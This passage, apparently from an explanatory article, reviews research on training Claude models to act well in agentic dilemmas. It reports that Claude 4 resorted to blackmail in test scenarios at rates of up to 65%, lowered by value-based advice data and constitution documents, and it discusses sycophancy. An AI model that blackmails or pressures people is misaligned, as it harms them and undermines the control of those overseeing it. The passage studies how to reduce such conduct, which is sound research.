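| Similar dilemmas, with the right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action and better reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Showing the model the right action did little, even though the training dilemmas closely resembled the test. Examples that also explained the action in terms of values worked much better. In the last row, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. This training was quite unlike the test, yet it worked as well as the training that most resembled the test, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour than the models trained on dilemmas like those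 in the test. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate of harmful actions was 19%.

Claude 4 behaved badly when it had tools and a task, and Kutasov and colleagues think this is largely because nearly all of its training in good behaviour consisted of chats. Adding descriptions of irrelevant tools to the chats substantially reduced the problem. So did changing what the model read before it learned to chat. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Such improvements generally lasted through later reinforcement learning.

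None of this work measured sycophancy, and blackmail is a poor stand-in for it because refusing to blackmail is almost always right, while refusing to change an answer is sometimes wrong. The results do suggest an alternative to training on thousands of examples in which the user is mistaken. A developer could train a model on responses that explain why a signed amendment should change an answer about a lease but a job title shouldn't, then test it with cues absent from training, such as praise or a favour. If those cues also had less effect after training, the model would have learned something more general than a rule about titles.

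Anthropic's own researchers give reason to doubt that this would happen easily. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues saw one such limit. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a dilemma when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude, so part of what the model had learned about good conduct was tied to the Claude character.
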